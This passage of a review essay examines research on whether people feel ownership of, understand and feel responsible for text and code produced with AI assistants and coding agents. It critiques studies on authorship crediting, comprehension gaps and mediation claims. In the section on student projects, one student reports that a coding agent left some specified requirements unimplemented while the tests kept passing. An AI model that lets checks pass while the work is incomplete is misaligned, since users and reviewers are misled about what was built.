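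All three kinds of generated postcard scored closer to the AI than the self-written one did (p < .001 in each case). Being able to edit or choose made no detectable difference to ownership, though it might have if participants could have changed more than 30 words. Participants who felt more in control of a postcard felt more ownership of it, even after the researchers allowed for the method. That fits the theory, but it is a correlation between two feelings, and already thinking of a text as theirs may lead people to remember having been in charge. Ownership also did not detectably differ between the half of participants who received texts from a model trained on their own writing and the half who only believed they did.

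For each kind of generated postcard, only six or seven of the 30 participants named the AI as an author, and most of the others gave just their own name. Draxler and colleagues call this the AI ghostwriter effect, meaning that users don't regard themselves as the owners of a generated text but don't publicly declare the AI as its author. Seventeen participants thought nobody should have to label such texts. Some of them called the AI a tool, and one expected people to take offence at a sender who "couldn't be bothered" to write.

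The second experiment, in December 2022, compared the AI with a human ghostwriter. Each of 96 participants received two postcards, supposedly one by an AI and one by a person called Sasha. GPT-3 had generated both. Participants felt slightly more ownership of the postcard when they thought an AI had written it (d = 0.21, p = .043). This time they chose the authors from a list that included "AI", "GPT-3", "Human", "Sasha" and their own name. Of the 96 participants, 71 credited the AI and 79 credited the human ghostwriter.

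Draxler and colleagues conclude that people credit an AI less readily than a person, and they report a highly significant difference. But they report a value of 31.92 from McNemar's test, which can't exceed 8 when two counts from the same people differ by eight, as theirs do. The difference could be fairly well supported or could easily be due to chance, depending on how the answers overlapped.

Compared with each other, the two experiments also suggest that whether people credit the AI depends heavily on the form they fill in. Fewer than a quarter of participants named the AI when they had to think of it themselves, and about three quarters did when it was on a list. People who see an empty author field under a postcard may fill in their own name out of habit. The weak link between feeling ownership and claiming authorship seems more robust. In the second experiment, the correlation between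 how much participants felt the text belonged to the AI and whether they named it was 0.24. The analyst's director can therefore infer very little from her name at the top of the briefing about whether she feels that it is hers.

The result about Sasha is relevant to Cummings's idea that people shift responsibility to a computer when they treat it as an agent. Participants felt less ownership when they believed a person, rather than an AI, had written for them. They used GPT-3 by pressing a "generate" button, which gave them little reason to see it as an agent. People may be more likely to see a chatbot as an agent if it discusses the draft with them, and they might then feel even less ownership, but these experiments can't show that.

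### Code written with ChatGPT

Writing postcards from an imaginary holiday is a minor task, and nobody would have had to answer for them. A recent experiment used tasks closer to real work and a much newer model. Bergh, Vassar and colleagues (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, gave computer science undergraduates 30 minutes for three short tasks in the programming language C. Some students could use ChatGPT, running GPT-4.5, and the others could use Google with its AI features switched off. The researchers assigned students to the two groups at random, while balancing the groups by gender. They analysed data from 55 of the 59 students, 29 with ChatGPT and 26 with Google.

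On every measure, the students with ChatGPT felt that less of the code was theirs:

| Measure | ChatGPT (29 students) | Google (26 students) | Size of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the code they called their own | 44.6% | 80.8% | g = 1.05 |
| Ownership scale, 1 to 5 | 2.92 | 4.30 | g = 1.11 |
| Would call themselves the sole developer | 2 | 13 | |
| Would acknowledge the tool or list it as secondary developer | 16 | 13 | |
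| Would list the tool as an equal or the primary developer | 11 | 0 | |

The *g* values express the difference in standard deviations, and values above 0.8 are conventionally considered large. The exact size is uncertain because there were so few students. The 95% confidence interval for the 36-point difference in the share of code runs from about 18 to 54 points. For the authorship question, the odds of giving the tool more credit were 13.4 times as high with ChatGPT (interval 4.0 to 44.8). All three results remain significant after correction for multiple tests.

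When asked about authorship, 27 of the 29 students who had ChatGPT said they would have given it at least an acknowledgement. Bergh and colleagues see the authorship answers as agreeing with the reluctance to credit AI that Draxler and colleagues reported, but the answers seem closer to showing the opposite. However, the students were choosing from a list of options in a questionnaire about imaginary publication, where it is again easy to be candid.

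The average for the ChatGPT group also combines two different ways of working. Fifteen students pasted in the instructions or starter code and accepted the solution. The other 14 wrote code themselves and used ChatGPT only to check or debug it. Bergh and colleagues don't report ownership scores separately for these students, but the difference between them could account for the whole result. If the 14 who wrote code had claimed as much ownership as the students with Google did, the 15 who pasted would have had to claim about 11% on average to bring the group's average down to 44.6%. Answers in the ChatGPT group were also much more spread out, as one would expect if some students felt a lot of ownership and others hardly any. So there may have been little or no loss of ownership among students who still wrote the code and a severe loss among those who didn't. That would support the premise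 better than the averages do, since the premise concerns people who don't write the output themselves.

The experiment also offers some evidence about intimate knowledge. Students with ChatGPT wrote better code than students with Google, scoring 89% against 69%, but they remembered less about it. On a quiz right after the session they scored 41%, against 53% for the Google group, and two days later the scores were 39% and 52%. The gap hardly changed, so the ChatGPT students seem to have taken in less at the start rather than forgotten faster. Right after the session, 22 of the 26 Google students could accurately recall a line of their own code, compared with 14 of the 29 ChatGPT students. Two days later, 12 of the ChatGPT students couldn't recall any line at all.

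The theory predicts this, because people who know their code less well should feel less ownership of it. But students with ChatGPT also spent less time on the tasks, about 16 minutes compared with 24, and presumably had less control over the code. The experiment therefore can't separate the effects of knowledge, control and investment.

### Whether the kind of content matters

People may mind not having written a poem more than not having written a tax form. In *LLMs as Writing Assistants*, Wasi, Islam and Islam (2024) asked 35 people how much they contribute when ChatGPT writes for them. Participants rated their contribution higher for non-creative work, such as assignments and formal letters, than for stories and poems. Wasi and colleagues interpret this as greater ownership of non-creative content, but their separate question about ownership did not distinguish between kinds of content.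 They report no statistical test of the difference in ratings.

If the difference is real, it may come from what writers value in a text. Carrera, Thomas-Mitchell and Wigdor (2025), in *Where Do I 'Add the Egg?'*, cite earlier research finding that academic writers care most about owning the ideas, and creative writers about owning the form and language. A poet who leaves the wording to a machine gives up most of what she would want to claim, while the analyst gives up less, provided the ideas in the briefing are her own.

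The programming results fit this view poorly. Code for a set exercise seems like non-creative work, yet ownership still fell substantially. Bergh and colleagues suggest that computing students may see code as a creative medium. That is possible, but nobody asked the students, and almost any result would fit the view if researchers decided which kinds of work were creative after seeing the results.

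How much text people accept may matter more than what kind of text it is. In *The Future of AI-Assisted Writing* (2023), participants reported very high ownership in an unfamiliar writing task, where they ignored or modified the tool's suggestions. Their sense of ownership dropped sharply in a familiar task when they could request text from the tool, and some said that after accepting several sentences they no longer felt the work was completely theirs.

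Wasi and colleagues also show how easily the answers change. At first, 6 of the 35 said that they owned what ChatGPT made for them. When asked again after a long explanation that prompts guide and shape the text, 10 said yes. When asked about text that they had gone on to modify, 22 did. The explanation was worded in a way that favours a yes, so some participants may have just been agreeable. The paper also gives the same percentages, 28.6% "yes" and 48.6% "maybe", for ownership after the first explanation and for willingness to submit generated text under one's own name. That could be a coincidence or a copying error. An error would matter because the second pair of figures is the paper's main evidence that people claim authorship of what they don't feel they own.

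### How large and consistent the drop is

People fairly consistently feel less ownership of a text as the AI's role in writing it grows. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) summarises earlier experiments in which ownership fell more when the AI acted as writer than as editor, and more with paragraph suggestions than with sentence suggestions. *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms* (2025), a review, cites a direct correlation between ownership and the share of the text the user wrote. In *Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior* (2026), a small study of students, those with limited access to a language model expressed more ownership of their essays than those with unlimited access.

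The size of the drop in ownership varies a great deal, mainly with how much the AI does. Bergh and colleagues found a drop of about a third of the range on a five-point scale. Zhang and colleagues found a smaller drop when they had 176 people write an email without help, a project proposal with AI suggestions, and a cover letter with suggestions from an AI "coach" called Emma. The tool offered at most one sentence at a time, and only on request. About 30% of the words in the assisted texts came from the AI. Ownership was 1.03 points lower for the proposal and 0.85 lower for the cover letter than for the email, about a sixth of the range on a seven-point scale.

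Even this figure may not be due entirely to AI. Every participant wrote the email alone and the other two texts with AI help, so the type of text may also have affected the scores. People might feel less attached to a proposal for an invented project than to an email, with or without help. However, the cover letter also scored lower than the email, although one might expect people to feel more attached to a text about themselves.

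Most participants in *From Use to Oversight* (2026) felt strong ownership of what they wrote with an AI assistant. They explained that they could write their own text and decide whether to use the assistant. This limits the premise more than it contradicts it, because these people were still writing. Overall, the evidence supports the premise for people who accept long stretches of generated text, but gives much less reason to worry about people who use AI for an occasional sentence.

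### Whether low ownership is just accurate

A student who pastes an exercise into ChatGPT and submits the answer is right to say that most of the code isn't hers. If the drop in ownership consists entirely of accurate judgments like this, the premise is true but not very interesting, because it means only that people notice who did the work.

The programming experiment gives some reason to think so. Students' average scores on the ownership scale, converted to percentages of its range, were 48% in the ChatGPT group and 82% in the Google group. When asked how much of the code was theirs, the groups gave similar figures of 44.6% and 80.8%. Either students' feeling of ownership very closely follows the contribution they reported, or they treated both as the same question.

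Other results suggest that feelings of ownership can change independently of how much a person contributes. In Draxler and colleagues' second experiment, participants contributed nothing to either postcard, yet they felt more ownership when they thought an AI had written it. Zhang and colleagues found that suggestions in the writer's own style raised ownership by 0.43 points even though writers accepted more AI text, which would have lowered ownership if it depended only on contribution. *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help* (Joshi and Vogel, 2024) is weaker evidence here, since a longer prompt is also more work. The effects that contribution doesn't explain are real but modest compared with the drop in ownership when people hand over the writing.

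An accurate feeling could still act as a moral buffer. The analyst is right that she didn't write the false reference, but she might wrongly conclude that she needn't answer for it. Her mistake would then be in inferring responsibility from ownership, and teaching her to feel more ownership would encourage a less accurate belief about who wrote the briefing.

Self-report scales are not well suited to settling this, partly because people mean different things by ownership. Participants in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) variously based it on who produced the text, whose ideas it contained, whose style it was in and who had done the thinking. Carrera and colleagues interviewed 18 creative writers and distinguished stylistic, conceptual and effort-based ownership. A single score combines these. The analyst may feel that the argument of her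 briefing is hers but the prose is not, while a colleague who polished every sentence of someone else's argument may feel the reverse, and both could circle 3 out of 5. The score would not show whether she thinks of the argument as hers, which may be what matters for checking references.

The scales also measure the feeling of ownership at only one moment. Participants in these experiments answered within minutes or hours of finishing, about work they would probably never see again. The analyst will have to present her briefing, answer questions about it and perhaps revise it for next year. On Pierce and colleagues' theory, all of that should make the briefing feel more like hers, but it will happen after she has sent it with the false reference in it.

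## Understanding and checking an output without owning it

The analyst might look up all twelve references, remove the false one and reread the briefing until she can present it without notes, and still feel that it isn't hers. *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) quotes a user who said of approving AI output, "I reviewed, I looked, I was in the loop ..."

If people often understand and check an AI output but still don't feel it is theirs, better checking won't remove the distance that the extended argument starts from. But some of them may understand the output less well than they think, which may be why it doesn't feel like theirs.

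### Speeches, edited books, translations and inherited code

Long before AI, people worked closely with texts they hadn't written. A politician may feel that a speech is hers even though her speechwriter drafted it and she barely changed it. It states positions she holds, she decided to give it, and journalists will quote it back to her for years. The speechwriter probably understands the text better than she does, because he knows which statistic he left out and why. If her feeling is genuine, a person can own a text without having written it or knowing it best.

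An editor may understand a manuscript thoroughly, check every line and catch a contradiction the author missed, but she would normally still call the book the author's. A translator has to decide what every sentence of a novel means, which few readers do, and she doesn't think of the novel as hers, though she may well think of the translation that way. So understanding a text isn't enough to make it feel like one's own, and people who work on someone else's text may feel ownership only of what they added.

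A programmer who takes over a billing system from a colleague at first neither understands it nor thinks of it as hers. After a year of repairs, she may know it better than anyone else in the company and still call it her colleague's. After five years she may call it hers, although he wrote most of the code. By then she has also made many decisions about it and answered the phone whenever it broke, so her growing knowledge may not be why she changed her mind.

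These imagined cases can only show that a strict rule has exceptions. Plenty of politicians presumably feel nothing for the speeches they read out. The editor and the translator are also imperfect models for the analyst because they have an author to defer to. An editor would wrong the author by calling the book hers, but the analyst wrongs nobody by calling the briefing hers. In Draxler and colleagues' postcard experiment, participants did feel slightly more ownership when they thought a machine rather than a person had written for them.

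The analyst's position is closer to the politician's, since both asked for a text, approved it and put their names to it. If the politician feels ownership because she stands behind the speech in public, the analyst may start to feel some too when she presents the briefing.

### Felt and tested understanding

When the analyst says that she understands the briefing, she is reporting *felt understanding*, her sense that she could follow and explain it. *Tested understanding* is what she can do when asked to explain the briefing, find a mistake in it or say what would change if one of its assumptions were false. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) summarises a classic study by Rozenblit and Keil in which people thought they knew how things such as bicycles and zips worked, but their confidence fell sharply when they had to explain the mechanisms in detail.

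AI assistance can widen the gap between how much people think they understand and how much they do. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) compared three designs for an AI assistant and found that people who used the standard one felt they understood a lot but learned the least. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) cites a study in which students who practised with unrestricted access to a language model later did worse in an exam without it, and didn't realise they had.

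In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), people who labelled texts with AI suggestions rated their understanding of the task higher than people who worked unaided did, but both groups failed checks of that understanding about equally often. The checks were fairly basic, so the extra confidence may still have been justified.

Much of this research measures how much people learned about a subject. The analyst claims only that she understands one document, which she can keep open in front of her. Programming experiments are closer to her case because researchers can question people about the code they have just produced.

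### How well people know code they generated

Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, timed how long people took to find errors planted in code. The 35 participants were students, academics and professional developers. Each wrote one short Java program alone, produced another with a chatbot, and only read the description of a third. They did not know they would have to study the code later. The experimenter then put four errors into each of the two programs the participant had produced and five into a ready-made solution to the third task.

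| How the participant came by the code | Errors found | Estimated time per error | Finds that participants put down to memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote it alone | 88.5% | 32.5 seconds | 59.3% |
| Produced it with a chatbot | 80% | 41.6 seconds | 34.3% |
| Had never seen it | 66.9% | 87.2 seconds | |

Participants knew generated code less well than code they had written, but much better than code they had never seen. Working with the chatbot closed more than four-fifths of the gap between unseen and self-written code in time per error, and about three-fifths of the gap in the share of errors found. The size of the remaining gap is uncertain, because the 95% interval for the time that authors saved runs from 1% to 38%. Some of the authors' advantage also came from remembering the original lines, which isn't quite the same as knowing how a program works.

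Participants' ratings of their own understanding only loosely matched how well they understood the programs when tested. Before searching for errors, 33 participants rated how well they understood their two programs. Twelve gave the generated program a lower rating, three gave it a higher one, and 18 rated both the same. Still, people who rated their understanding one point higher found errors about 20% faster. So when a programmer says she understands generated code, that is some evidence that she does, but she may not notice that she understands it less well than she would her own.

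In *More Code, Less Understanding?*, Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues found a similar loss in a larger experiment. They had 69 students, researchers and professional developers do one programming task with AI and another without. Participants then answered questions that a language model had written about their code, while looking at the code. The median score was 87.5% after working with AI and 100% after working without it. After adjusting for other differences, the researchers found that participants were about 6 percentage points less likely to answer a question correctly after using AI.

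The loss was very small among undergraduates, but it was severe in the task where AI helped most, writing a set of software tests. Average scores on that task were 55% with AI and 93% without, though only a dozen students did it.

Martin-Lopez and colleagues call the ability to answer such questions "code ownership", but in this report's terms they measured tested understanding. By their definition, somebody who doesn't understand her code can't fully own it. Whether that is also true when ownership means a feeling is in dispute.

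Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked about both in *(Im)Paired Programming*. They had 54 computer science students build a website for a variant of tic-tac-toe. Some used an agent, an AI system that edits the user's code directly. The others used a chatbot that gave at most five generic lines at a time, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

Students who used the agent scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on twelve questions about their own code, and they recognised that they understood it less well. They did not clearly do worse on questions about how the website would behave if a piece of code changed. Those questions probably depend least on memory, so the agent may have reduced students' familiarity with the code more than their grasp of how it worked. But they also did worse when asked what a piece of code was for. The chatbot users agreed more strongly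 that they understood their code (4.2 out of 5) than that it felt like their own (3.7).

Using AI doesn't always reduce understanding. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), participants studied code with or without AI help and then scored almost the same on a quiz, 3.22 and 3.23 out of 4. *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025), a small experiment with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, found that people changed an existing program more successfully with the assistant but understood it no better. In both experiments, participants started with code they had not written, so using AI could not deprive them of much that people learn by writing code themselves.

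The loss therefore seems to come mainly from handing over the writing. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports a randomised trial by Shen and Tamkin that is consistent with this. Of 52 developers, those who used AI during a learning task scored 17% lower on a later test without it, and those who delegated to the AI scored lowest.

### Reading, testing and verifying sources

Someone who says "I checked it" may have read the output, tested it or verified its sources. Reading can reveal contradictions, gaps and claims that the reader knows to be false, but it would not have revealed the analyst's false reference, which looked like the other eleven. Testing, which usually means running code, reveals failures in the cases the tester tries. A briefing has no real equivalent, although the analyst could check that its figures add up. Verifying sources means comparing the output with the material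 it relies on, which is how she would have discovered that the article didn't exist.

People also learn more from some of these checks than from others. A programmer can run a set of tests without reading the code, and an assistant could confirm that twelve articles exist without following the analyst's argument. If intimate knowledge is one of the routes to ownership, as Pierce and colleagues hold, reading should usually strengthen the feeling of ownership more than testing. A programmer could test a program thoroughly and truthfully report that she had checked it, yet have hardly any more reason to feel that it was hers.

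Testing is tempting because it is quick. Ten participants in Oertel and colleagues' experiment admitted checking the generated code only superficially, and one described the process as "tests pass, zap, done". Screen recordings showed no obvious difference between how participants checked generated code and how they checked their own. For example, 27 of the 35 ran the tests on the generated program, and 25 ran them on the program they had written. The chatbot had saved them about ten minutes, but they don't seem to have used that time for extra checks.

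People who review generated code more carefully tend to understand it better. In Balepur and colleagues' study, agent users could approve edits one file at a time, approve them all at once, or keep prompting, which accepted the edits automatically. The seven students who approved edits file by file averaged 78% on the comprehension questions, compared with 62% for the six who let them through automatically.

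The careful reviewers had also scored higher on a quiz beforehand, 71% against 60%, so they may have been better programmers to begin with. Even they did not reach the average of the chatbot users. Reviewing code doesn't seem to teach people as much as writing it, at least in a single session.

### Students whose agents also wrote the specification

The people in these experiments at least had to work out what to ask for. *Is This Code Mine?* (Pinto, de Freitas and Ribeiro, 2026) describes students who delegated much of that too. In a one-week assignment for an elective course at a Latican American university, 18 pairs of students built applications with coding agents. The course required spec-driven development, in which a specification sets out what the software must do and an agent writes code to match it. The human is meant to stay in control through the specification. But agents committed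 69% of the 277 specifications to the projects' version histories, and students explicitly declared only three as handwritten.

Of the 36 students, 33 answered a survey. They credited themselves with a median of 50% of the ideas and 20% of the code, and they had read a median of 30% of the generated code before committing it. 27% agreed that the code was truly theirs, and 33% agreed that the specification was. Most disagreed that they could explain any part of the code to a colleague (58%) or modify it without the agent (55%).

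Even so, 52% of the students (17) felt responsible for the code's defects, including six who could not have modified the code without the agent.

Many of these students could not have claimed that they had both understood and checked the code. Some had only checked that the application ran. "If it was working, I simply accepted it," one wrote. Another reported that the tests kept passing even though the agent had not implemented some of the specification's requirements.

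Students who had read more of the generated code felt more ownership of it (a rank correlation of 0.43) and said they knew it better (0.35). One would expect this if ownership depends on understanding. With 33 students, though, the correlation with ownership could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.7, and it would not be statistically significant after a strict correction for the 36 correlations that Pinto and colleagues calculated. More confident programmers also reported more ownership (0.57) and more knowledge (0.60). If they read more of the code too, their confidence could explain both correlations with reading.

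In 14 pairs, both partners answered the survey and one had made more commits than the other. The partner with more commits felt more ownership in 10 of these pairs (p = .046), but did not report significantly better knowledge of the code (p = .37). Differences between projects can't explain this, since both partners worked on the same one. People who steer an agent may therefore come to feel that the code is theirs without learning much about it.

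One student felt the code was theirs because they had the ideas, chose the technologies and tried to guide the AI. They claimed to have written none of it, and they had read none of it.

The study had no comparison group. Nobody tested what the students understood, so "knowledge of the code" here means how well they felt they understood it. The students were also answering their own instructor, although the survey didn't count towards their grade.

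The assignment made careful reading unusually hard because it required at least 100,000 lines of code. Students spent a median of eight hours on it, and reading that much code in that time would have meant reading more than three lines a second. Only three pairs reached the target, all with generated filler that the application never used. The median project had about 11,000 lines. Students with a more sensible target might have read more of their code and felt differently about it.

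### Whether missing ownership means missing understanding

The analyst says she understands the briefing and has checked it, but still doesn't feel that it is hers. She may be right, in which case checking has given her knowledge but no attachment. Or she may understand the briefing less well than she believes, and that may be why it doesn't feel like hers. One user in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* said they didn't call an output "mine" because they knew too little about the topic to evaluate it.

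If people who feel no ownership of an output usually don't understand it either, the feeling is a useful warning, and the analyst should read more closely. If people can know an output thoroughly and still feel detached from it, more checking would improve the briefing but wouldn't remove any moral buffer.

The programming experiments partly support the idea that understanding is missing. People know generated code less well. About half of Oertel and colleagues' participants reported no difference. In the ChatGPT experiment by Bergh and colleagues, weaker memory of the code went together with weaker ownership. But handing over the writing also reduces people's control and investment, so these experiments can't show that the lost knowledge itself lowers ownership.

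People also seem to feel detached from some outputs they understand. In *Optimized but Unowned* (2026), people felt less ownership of personal goals when a language model had written them, though they presumably understood the goals completely. Draxler and colleagues' postcards were probably just as easy to understand, since each was a few lines about a trip to New York. So a lack of understanding can't fully explain the detachment, though it may explain much of it for code and other outputs that are hard to follow.

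To separate the two readings, researchers would have to vary how thoroughly people check an output while keeping the way it was produced the same. They could give everyone the same generated briefing and randomly assign people to skim it, read it closely, or read it closely and verify every source. They would then test how well participants understood the briefing and ask separately whether it felt like theirs. If people feel little ownership because they lack understanding, their sense of ownership should rise with their test scores and approach that of people who wrote a briefing themselves. If checking gives people knowledge but no attachment, scores should rise with more thorough checking while ownership stays roughly the same.

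Closer checking takes longer, and spending time on something may itself create a sense of ownership. Another group should therefore spend just as long on the briefing without learning much from it, perhaps by correcting its formatting. No participant should be allowed to change the wording, because that would make them a part-author. With 64 people in each group, the experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two given groups.

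A limited search found no experiment like this, but some research comes close. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* cites a study in which people felt more ownership when they worked AI suggestions into a text by hand than when the software inserted them automatically. Doing it by hand takes more effort and probably more attention, so the result doesn't show whether understanding made the difference.

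*A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants* (2025) describes an experiment with Ivie, a tool that attaches short explanations to AI-generated code. Programmers answered 90.2% of comprehension questions correctly with Ivie and 65.0% with an ordinary chatbot. The researchers did not ask whether the code also felt more like the programmers' own, though a few more questions would have been enough to find out.

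## Whether weaker ownership weakens felt responsibility

The second premise of the extended argument is that the analyst feels less answerable for the false reference *because* the briefing feels less like her own. This requires only that a loss of ownership lowers felt responsibility. Felt responsibility can exist without ownership, since people often feel answerable for things that aren't theirs, as a babysitter does for someone else's child.

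The theory of psychological ownership gives some support to the claim that people feel less responsible for work that feels less like their own. Joshi and Vogel, for example, list a greater sense of responsibility among the benefits of feeling that something is one's own. But before generative AI, people who felt that a piece of work was theirs had usually done it, so the feelings of ownership and responsibility could both have come from doing the work. When a machine does the work, people can more easily have one feeling without the other. More of the students Pinto and colleagues surveyed felt responsible for the defects in their agents' code than felt that the code was theirs.

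### Measuring both feelings in one experiment

The most direct test of the premise is a writing experiment in *Delegated Minds* (Rose, Coors and Weinmann, 2026), in which 138 participants wrote either on their own or with a GPT-based assistant. Those with the assistant reported less of all three routes to ownership in Pierce and colleagues' theory: they felt less in control, felt they had invested less of themselves, and felt they knew the text less well. They also felt that the text fitted their idea of themselves less closely, and they reported less ownership and less responsibility. Rose and colleagues conclude that ownership "fully mediates" the fall in responsibility.

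A mediator is an intermediate step through which a cause produces its effect. In an invented example, participants rate their ownership and felt responsibility on scales from 1 to 7, and using AI lowers ownership by 1.2 points. Among participants who worked in the same way, those who rate their ownership a point higher tend to rate their responsibility half a point higher. Researchers would multiply these numbers to estimate the *indirect effect*, which is how much AI use changes responsibility through ownership. Here it is a drop of 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6 points.

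Researchers then look at the *total effect*, the whole difference in responsibility between people who used AI and people who didn't. If that difference is also 0.6 points, ownership accounts for all of it and the mediation is full. If the difference is 1.0 point, ownership accounts for 60% and the mediation is partial. The remaining 0.4 points are called the *direct effect*, which is slightly misleading because they include every route from AI use to responsibility that doesn't pass through ownership.

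*Optimized but Unowned*, which studied personal goals written by a language model, found that ownership partially mediated the effect of AI authorship on whether people later acted on their goals. Ownership accounted for 32% of that effect.

Full mediation is hard to establish because it means that AI use lowers responsibility only by weakening ownership. Researchers usually report it when the direct effect is too small for their sample to distinguish from zero. If Rose and colleagues split their 138 participants evenly, the 95% interval around a simple difference between the groups would extend about a third of a standard deviation either way. AI use could therefore also have lowered responsibility noticeably in some other way that the study was too small to detect. It would be safer to conclude that weaker ownership accounts for much of the fall in responsibility.

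Even a perfect result of this kind would not show that weak ownership *causes* weak responsibility. Experimenters can decide who uses AI, but they can't decide how much ownership each person feels, and whatever makes people feel ownership may also make them feel responsible. Effort could plausibly do both. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AI saves people two hours of work, that each hour of work adds 0.6 points of ownership and 0.3 points of responsibility, and that ownership has no effect on responsibility. AI use would then lower ownership by 1.2 points and responsibility by 0.6. People who felt one more point of ownership would also feel half a point more responsibility, because they had worked longer. If nothing else affected either feeling, a researcher who measured only the two feelings would get the same numbers as before and report full mediation.

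Feeling responsible for a text could also strengthen the sense of owning it, as it may for the politician who has to defend her speech in public. Some of the correlation may also come from the questionnaires, which ask people who have just finished a text to respond to two similar statements, "This text is mine" and "I am responsible for this text."

A better test would change how much ownership people feel without changing how much work they do. Zhang and colleagues came fairly close with suggestions in the writer's own style, which raised ownership by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale. If each point of ownership caused half a point of responsibility, as in the invented example, these suggestions would raise responsibility by only about 0.2 points. Assuming ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, an experiment would need about 800 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance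 of detecting this effect. Most experiments in this field are small enough that they could easily fail to detect a fairly substantial causal link.

Rose and colleagues also propose ownership as an explanation for the responsibility gap in work with AI. People's feelings can't show that a gap exists in Matthias's sense, so the study's result is closer to evidence of a moral buffer.

### Having a choice

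People may also feel less responsible because a machine has left them little to decide. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Don't blame me* with 274 people who supervised a simulated delivery drone. Each participant saw ten short flights. When the drone got into trouble, for example in bad weather, an alarm sounded. Ten seconds later, the participant had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. An AI system greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one selectable, depending on the participant's group.

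In the last flight, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated their agreement with "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a seven-point scale. Those with only one selectable action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, who did not detectably differ from one another. The effect was large, with differences between groups accounting for about 36% of the variation in the ranked answers, based on a standard conversion of the test statistic. Faas and colleagues had registered their plan in advance and recruited enough people to detect a medium-sized effect.

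Losing control seems to have lowered participants' felt responsibility in this experiment, even though they made nothing they could have felt was theirs. The experiment therefore doesn't test ownership, but it is a reason for caution about the writing experiment. AI assistance may also lower writers' felt responsibility by reducing their control. Because control is one route to ownership, their sense of ownership would then fall too, without causing the drop in responsibility.

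Participants with several actions felt more responsible for the last crash, even though nobody in any group could have prevented it. Felt responsibility may therefore depend on whether people *seem* to have a choice that matters. Earlier crashes could also explain the difference. In the first nine flights the AI never removed the correct action, so anyone with a single action who accepted it kept the drone in the air. For most of that group, the last crash was probably their first. The other groups made more mistakes, so they may have had earlier crashes in mind when they answered, and they would have been right to feel responsible for those.

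Faas and colleagues are inconsistent about whether the AI got more of the blame. In their abstract, they write that participants' judgments of how responsible the AI and its developer were did not change between conditions. In their results, they report no significant difference for the developer but a significant one for the AI (H = 11.35, p < .01), between participants with one action and those with six. They describe this difference only by saying that the judgments "varied more" with one action. The effect is small, accounting for about 3% of the variation.

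The discrepancy matters for Cummings's account, in which the moral burden seems to move from person to machine. If the abstract is right, participants with one action felt less responsible without holding anyone else more responsible. That would still be a moral buffer, but not displacement in Bandura's sense, which requires shifting responsibility to someone else.

The analyst could have edited the briefing, asked for a different one or written her own, so her position is closer to that of the participants who had two or more actions and whose felt responsibility did not drop. An employee who gets ten minutes to approve each briefing is closer to the participants who had a single action. He can technically refuse, as they could, but they refused in only 22 of 700 decisions, presumably because refusing would not have saved the drone.

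### Feeling responsible and agreeing to answer

A programmer could feel that generated code isn't her responsibility and still agree to fix it when it breaks. In *Whose Code Is It?*, Seo, Deldari and Mentis (2026) asked participants both whether they felt responsible for the code and whether they were willing to answer for it. Every participant programmed with AI assistants at three levels of autonomy. The assistant offered minimal help at the low level, made substantial suggestions at the medium level, and wrote the complete code at the high level.

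With each increase in the AI's contribution, developers felt less strongly that the code was theirs. They also felt less responsible for it at medium and high AI autonomy than at low, though they still felt some responsibility at every level. When they divided ownership and responsibility between themselves and the AI, their answers moved from mostly human at low autonomy to mostly AI at high autonomy. But the level of autonomy made little difference to their willingness to accept accountability for production systems (software that people depend on) or to describe openly how they had made the code.

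The results mostly support the premise that weaker ownership weakens felt responsibility, because people felt less responsible as their sense of possession fell. Citing only the answers that stayed stable would misleadingly suggest otherwise. A developer can accept accountability while privately thinking that the AI broke the software.

Seo and colleagues describe possession as falling with each increase in autonomy, but they describe a drop in responsibility only from low autonomy to the other two levels. This fits the premise poorly, because if ownership governed responsibility, responsibility should also have fallen between medium and high autonomy. It may have fallen by too little to detect. Camargo (2026), in *It Is Not My Code Anymore*, puts the number of participants at 30. Each participant could see how the three levels differed, which may have influenced the answers.

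Camargo concludes from this research, and from Draxler and colleagues' postcards, that feeling ownership, claiming authorship and accepting responsibility can be separate judgments. He imagines a language model that writes a division by zero into a university's software. A developer approves the change without reading it closely, and later a student can't enrol. The model wrote the faulty expression even though the developer approved it, but Camargo points out that this doesn't settle who should have caught the error or who must now restore the service. That depends on people's duties and how much control they had.

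Duties may also explain why Seo and colleagues' developers stayed willing to be accountable. Programmers know from their job descriptions that they have to repair the code, however they feel about it. An AI's contribution changes how they relate to the code but not what their employers expect of them. If so, their willingness is better evidence about professional norms than about psychological ownership, and people with weaker norms, such as students or hobbyists, might answer differently.

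Developers in an experiment can also easily promise accountability, because nothing has gone wrong yet. Camargo asks whether people would describe their relation to the code the same way after a failure as after a success, and notes that the programming studies don't show whether they would.

*When Some Use AI and Some Don't* (Nderemani, 2026), a master's thesis at Tampere University, surveyed students and working professionals who had used AI in group projects, asking them to recall both good and bad outcomes. Of the 29 with valid responses, 16 (55%) said they took personal responsibility when AI work went wrong, while only 4 (14%) claimed personal credit when it went well. The 95% intervals are about 38% to 72% for responsibility and 6% to 31% for credit, so the asymmetry is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

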